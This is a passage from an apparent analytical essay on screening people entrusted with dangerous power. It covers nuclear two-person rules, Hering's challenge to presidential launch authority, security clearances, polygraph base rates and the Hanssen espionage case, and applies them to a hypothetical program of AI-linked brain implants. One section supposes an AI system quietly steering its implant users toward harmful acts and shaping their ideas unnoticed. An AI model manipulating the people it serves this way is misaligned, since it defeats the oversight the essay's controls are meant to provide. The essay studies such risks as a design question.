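The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers the weapons' vulnerabilities, including ways to bypass their safeguards. The instruction gives no reason, but a person with that knowledge could presumably do something wrong that a partner would not recognize. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Slate for *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that he had worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles by himself. He never tried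 it, so this is only his word, but if he was right, the keys and votes were a weaker barrier than they looked.

### Friends, commanders and shared beliefs

None of these measures does much to stop two people who like each other from colluding. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold code material to the Soviet Union, recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, and later his brother and son. Walker's case involved codes, not warheads, but it shows why the average trustworthiness of a workforce can be a poor guide to the risk of collusion, because a recruiter looks for the colleague most likely to agree. Changing partners often and unpredictably would make such recruitment harder, though it would also break up teams that work well together.

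Rank creates a different kind of dependence. According to Wiese, missile crew commanders train their deputies on the job. A deputy who learned the correct procedure from a commander may not be well placed to object when the commander departs from it.

The exam cheating at Malmstrom is a documented case of collusion among certified launch officers. None of the first 34 officers identified had reported it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about 3 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it was about 1 in 17 billion. But the officers' decisions were not independent, because they had a common reason to keep quiet and most of them presumably knew that the others were keeping quiet too. Misusing a missile is much more serious than sharing exam answers, and far fewer people would go along with it. Even so, multiplying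 small individual probabilities would underestimate the risk of collusion among officers who share a workplace, a grievance and a secret.

People can also fail together even when each of them does the job properly. If two conscientious officers receive the same false but convincing order, it will pass their checks and they will turn their keys, as will the officers in the second capsule. The four officers' votes confirm that a valid-looking order has arrived, but they don't test the judgment of whoever gave it.

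### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Air Force major Harold Hering raised this problem while training to be a launch officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that Hering asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Hering had assumed that some check would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

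The Air Force removed Hering from the course. According to Slate, it said the answer was beyond his "need to know", and he replied that he did need to know "because I am a human being". He wanted to be sure that an order was lawful, and did not say he would disobey a lawful one. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He became a long-haul truck driver and later counseled people for the Salvation Army. Decades later he told Slate that he had thought his actions were proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

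The Air Force had some reason to be firm. An officer in an underground capsule can't examine the president's mind, and deterrence suffers if crews might hesitate. But this is an argument for having somebody check the order before it reaches the capsule, rather than for leaving it unchecked.

Hering's case also shows that "reliability" has two meanings in the PRP. Wiese explains that the program weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who might not launch when ordered. Hering had shown no sign of wanting to start a war on his own and had not refused to fire. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, the historian Wellerstein (2017), who tracked Hering down for a radio documentary, sees his dismissal as reflecting what reliability means for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Air Force was right to worry about Hering if reliability means obedience, but he looks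 like a false positive if it means sound judgment and integrity.

### One person at the top

The president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, if warning systems detected an attack, the president would confer with military leaders, choose a response, give codes from a card as proof of identity, and send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which would carry it out. Military leaders can advise the president but cannot overrule the order. They are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

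The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines deliberate unauthorized use to include "a nuclear detonation not authorized by the President", so a president cannot commit that offense, even by giving a reckless order.

Presidents are also exempt from the PRP. A psychiatrist who evaluated airmen for the program writes, in a piece excerpted in Daily Kos' *The popular vote loser may have passed his physical but…*, that the commander-in-chief is the only person in the chain not subject to its certification. Wellerstein has found no comparable screening at the top of the chain.

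This arrangement began, for respectable reasons, as a restraint on the military. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how US forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan on August 19, 1945. When President Truman learned of the plan, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Requiring an elected civilian's approval was meant to prevent a general from using the bomb on his own initiative.

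Speed is another reason the president doesn't need a second official's agreement. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. Detecting the attack and carrying out an order would take up part of that time, so the president might have less than 10 minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, an enemy could also prevent retaliation by killing that official or cutting them off. Air University's *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* defends the current process as neither haphazard nor "insane", and notes that a president would not contact military forces directly.

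Vetting a president, unlike vetting a lieutenant, would also give an official the power to partly undo an election by declaring the president unfit for nuclear duty. Wellerstein would like standards similar to the PRP's at the top, but he acknowledges that it would be difficult to give anyone the authority to apply them.

An election is a form of initial screening, but a president's condition can change afterward. The Federation of American Scientists mentions John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication, Richard Nixon's heavy drinking, and Ronald Reagan's Alzheimer's diagnosis five years after he left office. A missile officer who drank heavily or took strong painkillers would have had to satisfy a clinician and a commander of their fitness for duty.

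Slate recounts a report that James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, was worried enough to ask officers to check any "unusual orders" from the president with him first. If the report is true, Schlesinger was improvising a two-person rule for the presidency, though his authority to do so is doubtful. Wellerstein concludes from 2015 Air Force doctrine and an interview with former defense secretary William Perry that a nuclear order does not need to pass through the secretary of defense.

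Wellerstein worries less about a raving president than about a sane one who gives a rash order under pressure. No psychiatric screen would catch that, but requiring a second person's consent might. The need for speed is a weak objection when the United States is considering a first strike and no missiles are on their way. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use, and one would make the secretary of defense notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, cautions that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep its commitment to use them against an adversary who inflicts extreme damage. A second vote would leave that commitment in place but make it less certain. The case for letting one person start a nuclear war is much weaker than the case for letting one person order retaliation,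 which seems fairly strong to many people who otherwise dislike the system.

### Pairing people with implants

An unaugmented partner for each of the twelve researchers in the earlier scenario would count under the Air Force's standard only if the partner could follow the implant recipient's work. Otherwise, the recipient would in effect be alone in a no-lone zone.

The company could still use unaugmented partners for acts that anyone can recognize. It could require a second person's approval before a recipient copied an AI system's files or released the system to the public, as some organizations do for their computer administrators. The second person would not have to understand the research to know that nobody had asked for a copy. Advice is harder to control this way, because a colleague's approval of a 400-page safety argument adds little if the colleague cannot follow it.

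Two recipients paired under the rule would not be independent if they used the same AI system. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is steering its users toward some harmful act, and it steers all of them equally well, the chance that both partners fail together is at least 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in a million expected if they failed independently. Adding the other ten recipients doesn't reduce it. The partners could fail together without ever having discussed the act.

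Coupling the partners to AI systems from different developers would help, as long as similar training had not given both systems the same flaw. The company could also have different technicians maintain the two partners' implants, for the same reason that the Air Force separates the people who install seals from those who store them.

The rule about interim certification would be awkward to copy. A cautious company might treat recipients as provisional for their first year, until it knew how the implant had affected them, and refuse to pair two provisional people. But the first twelve would all be provisional at once, so the company couldn't pair any of them with each other. It could stagger the implant surgeries, but that would delay the work and leave the first recipient without an augmented partner for a year.

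The Sigma 14 restriction would be easier to adapt and probably more useful. The twelve look for flaws in AI systems, so they would know better than anyone how to get around the safeguards. The company could therefore have other people hold its passwords and make its release decisions. The twelve would still have great influence through their advice, but they could no longer carry it out themselves.

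### The people who run the implant program

Somebody also has to decide who gets an implant, what the AI system may do through it, and when engineers may change the software. That person might be a chief executive, a major investor or a general. If the company screens only recipients, it will never screen this person, who could affect all twelve recipients at once by ordering a change to the AI system. If the company defines an unauthorized change as one that the chief executive has not approved, a rule against unauthorized changes won't cover any change the chief executive orders.

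The reasons for exempting a president mostly do not apply to the company's chief executive, whom nobody elected. Hardly any change to an implant's software would need a decision within ten minutes. An emergency shutdown might, but the company could let one person order a shutdown while requiring two to change the AI system's goals. The argument from civilian control is stronger, because recipients should answer to somebody outside their own group, and a chief executive whom they could easily remove would be a poor check on them. This is a reason to keep the recipients from choosing who screens the chief executive, but it does not justify an exemption from screening.

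A recipient might eventually ask a version of Hering's question, which is how they can know that a software update comes from someone who ought to be sending it and who is in their right mind. The company could, for example, require approval from a board or an outside inspector that each recipient could verify, and promise that nobody would lose an implant for asking. The board would still have to judge whether the update was safe. If only augmented people could understand the update, the board would depend on advice from the people whose minds it might change.

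## Security clearances and polygraph screening

Before a commander certifies a lieutenant for nuclear duty, the lieutenant must be eligible for a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Clearances cover far more people than the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and most have no commander watching them on and off duty. The government judges them mainly from forms, records and interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph test. A company or regulator with a large pool of implant candidates would probably begin with similar checks.

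### From questionnaire to appeal

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as past jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. For Top Secret and Secret clearances, this has long been the SF-86. The government began replacing that form in 2026 and collected a little over 300 of the new forms that spring, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

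Investigators then compare the answers with official records and, for the more sensitive jobs, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 percent of the federal government's investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

An official called an adjudicator reads the results and decides whether to grant the clearance. The adjudicator applies 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct (which includes lying on the form), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. According to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a job site's guide to the official figures, the adjudicator weighs nine factors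 about the "whole person", such as how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. A bad fact under one guideline does not decide the case by itself. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favor of national security, whereas a criminal court gives the benefit of the doubt to the accused.

None of the clearance guidelines covers influence by an AI system. The closest is the guideline on foreign influence, under which adjudicators consider whether an applicant's ties abroad could expose them to pressure. Screeners in an implant program could ask a similar question about the people who maintain the implant and train the AI system behind it.

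Applicants whom the adjudicator is inclined to refuse get a written Statement of Reasons and 20 days to respond, and they can contest it at a hearing. The Defense Department's appeals office reviewed 462 denials in 2021, upholding 335 and clearing the other 127 people, more than a quarter of the total, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). The error rate among all denials may be lower, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and some may have paid off their debts in the meantime. Still, an implant program without an appeal would presumably leave a fair number of errors uncorrected.

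Under some guidelines, including those on money, alcohol and drugs, the Defense Department can grant a clearance with conditions that keep the risk manageable, rather than deny it. A company could similarly give a candidate it had doubts about an implant with fewer functions, if the implant's design allowed it.

### Who gets refused

The last detailed public count is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government. On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had access. The total is probably still similar. A GAO official told Congress in February 2026 that the government relies on "over four million personnel with security clearances", according to the House Oversight Committee's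 *Hearing Wrap Up*.

Denials are harder to count, because ODNI blacked out the denial rates in its 2019 report and has not published a later edition. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020* (2021) reports, based on a records request, that the Defense Department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 through 2019. For fiscal 2021, Jones found 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 completed Defense cases, or about 0.2 percent. Those cases included other kinds of vetting decisions, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

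Intelligence agencies can be much stricter, or at least appear to be. In fiscal 2015, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of its initial cases and the National Security Agency denied 6.1 percent, while the FBI denied 0.1 percent. But the FBI could reject applicants earlier under a different label, and those rejections were not counted as clearance denials.

The reasons for denial are more informative than the rates. Jones breaks down 486 Defense Department denials of contractors in 2017 by the guidelines cited. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some denials cited several.

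| Guideline cited | Denials | Share of the 486 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 | 78% |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 21% |
| Drug use | 66 | 14% |
| Criminal conduct | 63 | 13% |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 7% |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 5% |
| Alcohol | 21 | 4% |
| Sexual behavior | 3 | 1% |
| Psychological conditions | 2 | Under 1% |

Allegiance to the United States does not appear in the list. The system turns away people with unpaid debts far more often than people with doubtful loyalties. Checking for debt makes sense, since some spies have sold secrets to get out of it. But debt also dominates the list because banks and courts keep records of it, while an applicant's secret sympathy for a foreign government leaves no comparable record.

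Mental illness alone almost never leads to the denial or loss of a clearance. From 2012 to 2018, the main Defense adjudication office took about 2.36 million actions, and only 12 were denials or revocations for psychological issues alone. This is humane, and it removes one reason to avoid treatment, which was a serious problem in the PRP. It also means adjudicators have little experience removing people because their judgment has changed, which an implant program might need to do.

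The 2017 denials show that investigations can uncover problems applicants don't disclose. In 165 of the 486 cases, the applicant already had an interim clearance. In 151 of those 165, the full investigation found a problem that the applicant had not disclosed and the initial checks had missed. A company should finish its investigations before implanting anyone, because removing an implant is harder than withdrawing an interim clearance.

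### Continuous vetting

For decades the government rechecked people with clearances at fixed intervals, every five years for Top Secret. Between checks, it relied mostly on them to report their own problems. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, found that some convicted spies had seen the five years between checks as an opportunity. Some of them spied more intensively and planned to leave the government before the next check.

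Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces the fixed intervals with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search sources such as arrest and financial records for new information and alert security staff, who decide whether anything needs investigating. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, though the PRP manual still calls for them. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) notes that, according to the council, agencies have enrolled everyone in national security jobs. Enrollment has been slower for "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but no classified access. It had reached only 54 percent by mid-2026, although the council had planned to finish the previous autumn.

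This is an improvement because the government can now learn of an arrest within days or weeks, when under the old system it might have taken years. But someone still has to review the alerts. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. The number of cases waiting for a follow-up investigation tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

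Employees may stay in their jobs while their cases are unresolved. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors have complained that they get no reliable timetable for resolving such cases and that some of the employees involved still work in trusted positions. In September 2026 an inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive jobs despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes this, saying it is "simply incorrect" to suggest that they held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

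Much of the delay comes from a computer system meant to handle every stage of vetting. The Defense Department planned to have it fully working in 2019 and now expects to finish it by the end of fiscal 2027. By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it is supposed to replace, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The council has moved the end date for the whole reform from 2026 to 2028, and in mid-2026 it rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor".

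Initial Top Secret clearances have become faster. GAO reports that they took an average of 206 days in early 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, against a goal of 114 days. The Performance Accountability Council's comparable figure for a year later was 148 days.

It is much harder to tell whether the system makes good decisions. GAO checked 305 of the statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances and found 191 (63 percent) inaccurate or incomplete. In one case, an agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in a quarter, while its own records showed 142. ODNI officials said they used the data to judge progress on speed but not on other goals. In July 2026, GAO urged ODNI to act on its priority recommendations, which it said could strengthen oversight of clearances (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

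Like the PRP's removal figures, even perfect records of denials would not count the threats that the system had cleared by mistake.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner takes a stronger reaction to the questions that matter than to other questions as a sign of deception. But people also react strongly because they are anxious, angry or afraid that the examiner won't believe them.

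The best-known assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Energy Department commissioned it after a spy scare at the nuclear weapons laboratories led Congress to order polygraph tests for thousands of employees, many of them scientists who thought the tests were unsound. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically a mock crime that only some participants had committed. It concluded that in such cases, for people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

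Screening employees with a polygraph is harder than investigating a specific incident, because the examiner does not know what, if anything, the person has done. A detective can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed classified information to anyone unauthorized. A loyal employee who once said too much to a spouse may not know how to answer, and may react more strongly than a practiced spy. The National Research Council therefore thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening than in specific investigations. It found only one field study of screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

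A spy can also learn countermeasures, since people can deliberately alter every bodily signal that the polygraph records. The committee could not tell how well countermeasures work against an examiner who is looking for them, but a foreign intelligence service has a strong incentive to train its agents to use them.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening would involve, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 would be a coin flip and 1 would be perfect. It differs from the percentage of correct answers. The committee thought a real polygraph would score below 0.90 in screening.

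The scores of liars and truthful people overlap, so the agency has to choose a cutoff score above which a person fails. The committee worked out the results for a low cutoff, which catches most of the spies but also fails many loyal employees, and for a high one, which spares the loyal employees but misses most of the spies.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
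| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict setting, 1,606 people fail and 8 of them are spies, so a person who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being one. The agency must either investigate all 1,606 or damage the careers of about 200 loyal people for each spy it stops. The lenient setting produces a manageable 41 failures, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs and have a passed polygraph on file.

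The lenient test also classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing would classify 99.9 percent correctly. When threats are this rare, the percentage of correct results reveals almost nothing about how well a test detects them.

Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but no such second test exists for identifying spies. The committee therefore advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

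### Base rate and accuracy

To find the number of false alarms for each spy caught, divide the failure rate of loyal employees by that of spies, then multiply by the number of loyal employees per spy. In the strict setting, 16 percent of loyal employees and 80 percent of spies fail the test, a ratio of 0.2. There are 999 loyal employees for each spy, so the agency gets 0.2 × 999, or about 200, false alarms for every spy it catches.

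If detectives give the same test to a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, there is one innocent suspect for each guilty one. The test then produces 0.2 × 1 false alarms per guilty person caught, or one for every five. That ratio is about 1,000 times lower than before because guilt is so much more common in this group, even though the test is no more accurate. A detective and a security officer can therefore correctly reach opposite opinions of the polygraph.

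Better accuracy would help, but the improvement would have to be large. To catch 8 of the 10 spies among the 10,000 employees with only one false alarm per spy caught, the test could fail only about 0.08 percent of loyal people, roughly 1/200 of the rate in the committee's hypothetical test. The American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy from 80 to 98 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Most of those projects studied specific incidents. Even a screening test that correctly classified 98 percent of spies and 98 percent of loyal employees would produce about 20 false alarms for each spy caught.

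The figure of one spy per 1,000 employees is a pessimistic guess. PERSEREC counts a little over 200 Americans convicted of spying since World War II, while more than 20 million held clearances, which is about 1 in 100,000. Many spies surely escaped conviction, but even if there were ten times as many as were convicted, the strict test would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each spy it caught.

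### Aldrich Ames and the deterrence argument

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. While he was spying, he passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than he could have afforded on his salary.

The Ames case illustrates the harm a false negative can do, but a single case can't show how often spies pass polygraphs. Robert Hanssen's case doesn't help estimate that rate, because the FBI never polygraphed him while he was spying. The National Research Council was particularly worried about overconfidence. If officials think a passed test proves loyalty, they may relax other precautions, such as asking where a colleague's money comes from, and a weak test might then be worse than no test.

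Defenders of the polygraph reasonably argue that it can be useful without being accurate. An employee who expects a test may decide not to spy, a would-be infiltrator may not apply, and a nervous applicant may confess to something before the test begins. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some effect of this kind. A later federal study, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, also concluded that the polygraph has value as a deterrent.

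But the effect depends on what people believe about the machine. The committee found no evidence that a working polygraph draws out more confessions than an inert box the subject believes is a polygraph. The deterrent should therefore be weakest against people who have read the research, and people clever enough to be chosen for an AI-coupled implant probably would have. Deterrence also works only on people who are deciding whether to do wrong, so it would not help with a recipient who was ill, or whose ideas an AI system was shaping without being noticed.

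The Energy Department moved partway toward the committee's view. In 2006 it stopped giving polygraphs to applicants and employees without a specific reason, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power, though it kept some random testing. The number of employees subject to testing fell from a planned 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500. The department also ruled out revoking anyone's access because of a polygraph result alone. This seems a sensible compromise, because testing people already under some suspicion raises the base rate.

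### The same test for 1,000 implant candidates

This example uses the same invented pool as before, 1,000 implant candidates of whom 10 are dangerous, and assumes that those 10 already intend to misuse the implant. Everyone takes the National Research Council's hypothetical test at its strict setting instead of the made-up screen used earlier. The pool and the test are both illustrative, and a real polygraph would probably do worse. The 1 percent rate of dangerous candidates is ten times the committee's figure for spies, on the guess that unusual power would attract some of the wrong people and that foreign governments would try to place agents among the recipients.

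The test rejects 8 of the 10 dangerous candidates and passes the other 2. It also rejects 16 percent of the 990 safe candidates, or about 158 people. Of the 834 candidates who remain, about 0.24 percent are dangerous, compared with 1 percent before screening.

The company now picks its recipients at random from those who passed. If each recipient independently has a 0.24 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that the first 20 are all safe is 0.9976 to the 20th power, or about 95 percent.

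| Recipients | Chance of at least one dangerous person, no screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 18% | about 5% |
| 200 | about 87% | about 38% |

This gain is worthwhile for 20 recipients, but it is not enough for 200 if one dangerous person could do irreparable harm. (For 200 people picked from this pool of 834, the figure is actually about 42 percent, because they would make up nearly a quarter of the pool.) So a company that relied on screening would have a strong reason to keep the number of recipients small. But that would concentrate the power of the implants among fewer people, which some people would object to more than the risk of a bad recipient.

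The polygraph looks better here than it did for the Energy Department because, as in the earlier example, the company has more candidates than it needs. It could even use a less accurate test, though safe candidates would bear most of the harm. With an accuracy index of 0.80, a test set to catch the same 8 people would reject roughly 360 safe candidates instead of 158, while the chance that at least one of the 20 recipients is unsafe would rise only from about 5 percent to 6.

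Some truthful people might be more likely than others to fail a polygraph. The committee cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups, and truthful people who know that others suspect them, can show the same reactions as liars. If a company rejected everyone who failed, the recipients it accepted could be no more honest than the people it turned away, only calmer or more used to being believed. That would be a serious objection to using the test if those recipients were going to have a large influence on everybody else's future.

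### Spies who were loyal when they were cleared

The calculation assumes that the 10 dangerous candidates are already dangerous when they are tested. However, only one of the more than 200 convicted spies in PERSEREC's research appears to have entered government work intending to betray it. That was Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba. The others apparently deserved to pass their first vetting and turned later, after money trouble, a grievance or divided loyalties.

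This finding covers only spies who were caught, and someone who joined in order to spy might be better trained and harder to catch. Initial vetting may also have kept other infiltrators out, in which case their absence from the list is partly due to screening. It is also hard to establish what someone intended when they started work decades earlier. Still, even if the true number of infiltrators were ten or twenty times higher, most of the spies would have been people who turned to spying after they joined.

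The implant calculation changes greatly if only 1 of the 10 dangerous candidates already has bad intentions and the other 9 develop them after the operation. Those 9 have nothing to hide when they are tested, so they fail no more often than anyone else. The test will probably catch the one who is lying and reject one or two of the other 9 by chance. On average, nearly 8 of the 10 pass, and the chance of having at least one of them among 20 recipients falls from about 18 percent to about 17 percent, rather than to 5 percent as in the earlier calculation.

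A background investigation might do somewhat better, because it looks for circumstances, such as debt, that could later lead a person to betrayal. But the National Research Council found no plausible, explicit theory connecting past conduct like drug use with a later betrayal of a different kind. Such a theory would probably be hard to develop, because by PERSEREC's count there are about 200 known cases among more than 20 million people, and the motives in those cases varied widely.

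Continuous vetting is the obvious response, and in some ways it would be easier for an implant program than for the government. A company with 20 recipients could investigate every alert by hand within a day, so it would avoid a backlog like the government's 27,000 cases. But automated checks find only what police, banks and similar institutions record. They might have caught spending like Ames's, and they would catch a recipient who began taking bribes carelessly. They would miss a recipient who had become reckless or had started to trust an AI system too much, because no outside institution records such changes.

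The company could also repeat the polygraph every year. If all 20 recipients were trustworthy and the test wrongly failed 16 percent of such people, about three would fail each year, with a 97 percent chance of at least one failure. The company would then have to decide whether to suspend the implants of people who had probably done nothing wrong, and it would have no better test to check the results.

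## Robert Hanssen's two decades of spying inside the FBI

For most of Robert Hanssen's career, the FBI investigated agents when it hired them, then mostly trusted them and ran almost none of these continuing checks. Hanssen joined in January 1976 and spied for Moscow, on and off, from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he would have had to retire.

The main public account of what went wrong is the 31-page summary of *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The office reviewed more than 368,000 pages of records and interviewed more than 200 people, including Hanssen. His statements call for some caution because he had good reason to blame the FBI for making his spying easy.

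### Three periods of spying

In 1979 Hanssen began working in New York on Soviet counterintelligence, which meant catching Soviet spies. Within eight months, while on duty, he had delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The GRU paid him at least $21,000. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife, Bonnie, found him reading a GRU message in the basement. By his account, he confessed to a priest, who told him that he did not have to turn himself in and suggested giving the money to charity.

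His most damaging period of spying began in October 1985, when he wrote to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service. Over six years he handed over thousands of pages, including US plans for nuclear war and the names of Soviet officers who secretly worked for the United States. The KGB gave him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He broke off contact in December 1991 and later said he had done so out of guilt. The Inspector General doubts this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new search for a mole. He started spying again in 1999, when he was heavily in debt, and continued until his arrest.

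At least three of the people Hanssen exposed were executed. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who passed two polygraphs, had named two of them to the KGB four months before Hanssen did, so Hanssen's information confirmed Ames's.

### The applicant of 1976

Hanssen looked like a good candidate. He had a chemistry degree and a master's in business, had qualified as an accountant, and had spent four years in the Chicago police. The FBI's background investigation and interviews turned up no sign that he might become a spy.

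Investigators missed Hanssen's deep insecurity, his father's emotional abuse of him and his fascination with espionage. He had loved James Bond from a young age, and he collected a Walther PPK pistol, a Leica camera and a shortwave radio, and opened a Swiss bank account. An investigator might usefully have asked about the bank account. The rest would have been true of many harmless people, and an interest in spies is not unusual in someone who wants to catch them.

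As far as anyone knows, Hanssen, like most convicted spies, had not yet betrayed anything when he was hired, so there would have been nothing for a records check or polygraph to find.

### One reinvestigation in 25 years

The most visible evidence of Hanssen's spying after 1979 was money. He put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He kept as much as $100,000 in a gym bag in his closet, and he bought a Mercedes for a stripper he had befriended. The FBI never asked him to fill in a detailed financial disclosure form. He told the Inspector General that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure.

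A form alone might not have caught him, since he was already lying to people about family wealth and good investments. The FBI would have needed to check his answers against bank records. Even that would have done little to reveal the first period, when he received only about $21,000 over a year and a half, or the gym bag.

The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once, in 1996, when he was between periods of spying. The investigators did not interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports, and they spoke mostly to references he had supplied. Reinvestigations were often casual. In *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by former FBI and CIA director William Webster, describes retired agents who sometimes simply asked serving agents whether a colleague was "CARLABFAD", an acronym for nine topics including character,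 loyalty and alcohol use. Hanssen's reinvestigation still raised questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody pursued them.

Hanssen never took a polygraph either. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. The worry was reasonable, but they could have chosen a better check instead of leaving the gap open. The stronger argument for testing is that the prospect of a polygraph might have frightened Hanssen. The Inspector General writes as if he would have failed one, which is possible, but Ames passed his.

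### Warnings that went nowhere

Hanssen's colleagues saw some of the evidence against him without needing a test. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning. His colleagues decided they could not trust him with secrets and informally tried to limit what he learned. A supervisor heard about the breach but did not record it.

A few years later he broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors and read secret files on Soviet cases. He grew nervous and reported himself, claiming he had wanted to demonstrate a security flaw. Nobody questioned the story. Later, FBI technicians found password-breaking software on his machine. He said he had needed it to connect a color printer, and he kept his access. His personnel and security files recorded none of his security violations, so each new supervisor would have seen at most one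 odd incident.

Hanssen's violations showed that he was unfit to handle sensitive information, though the Inspector General notes that they did not prove he was a spy. Unfitness is much easier to establish than espionage, and the FBI could have moved him to other work without suspecting him of treason.

The most direct warning came from Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent. In August 1990 Wauck heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report. No rule required him to pass it on, and no office existed to collect such reports. Hanssen spied for another 16 months before a long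 pause, and the FBI did not begin investigating him until ten years after Wauck's report.

The failure at the Bangor submarine base was that sailors and Marines kept quiet about disturbed colleagues. Wauck did speak up, about a member of his own family, which must have been very hard to do, but his report made no difference.

### Searching for his own name

From 1995 Hanssen worked at the State Department as the FBI's liaison. The job took a few hours a day, nobody supervised him, and in six years nobody wrote him a performance evaluation. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held files on its investigations.

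He used it to find out whether the FBI suspected him. According to the Commission, he searched for his name in several spellings, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations, and the "dead drops", hidden places where he and the Russians left packages for each other. He also looked up Hillary and Chelsea Clinton.

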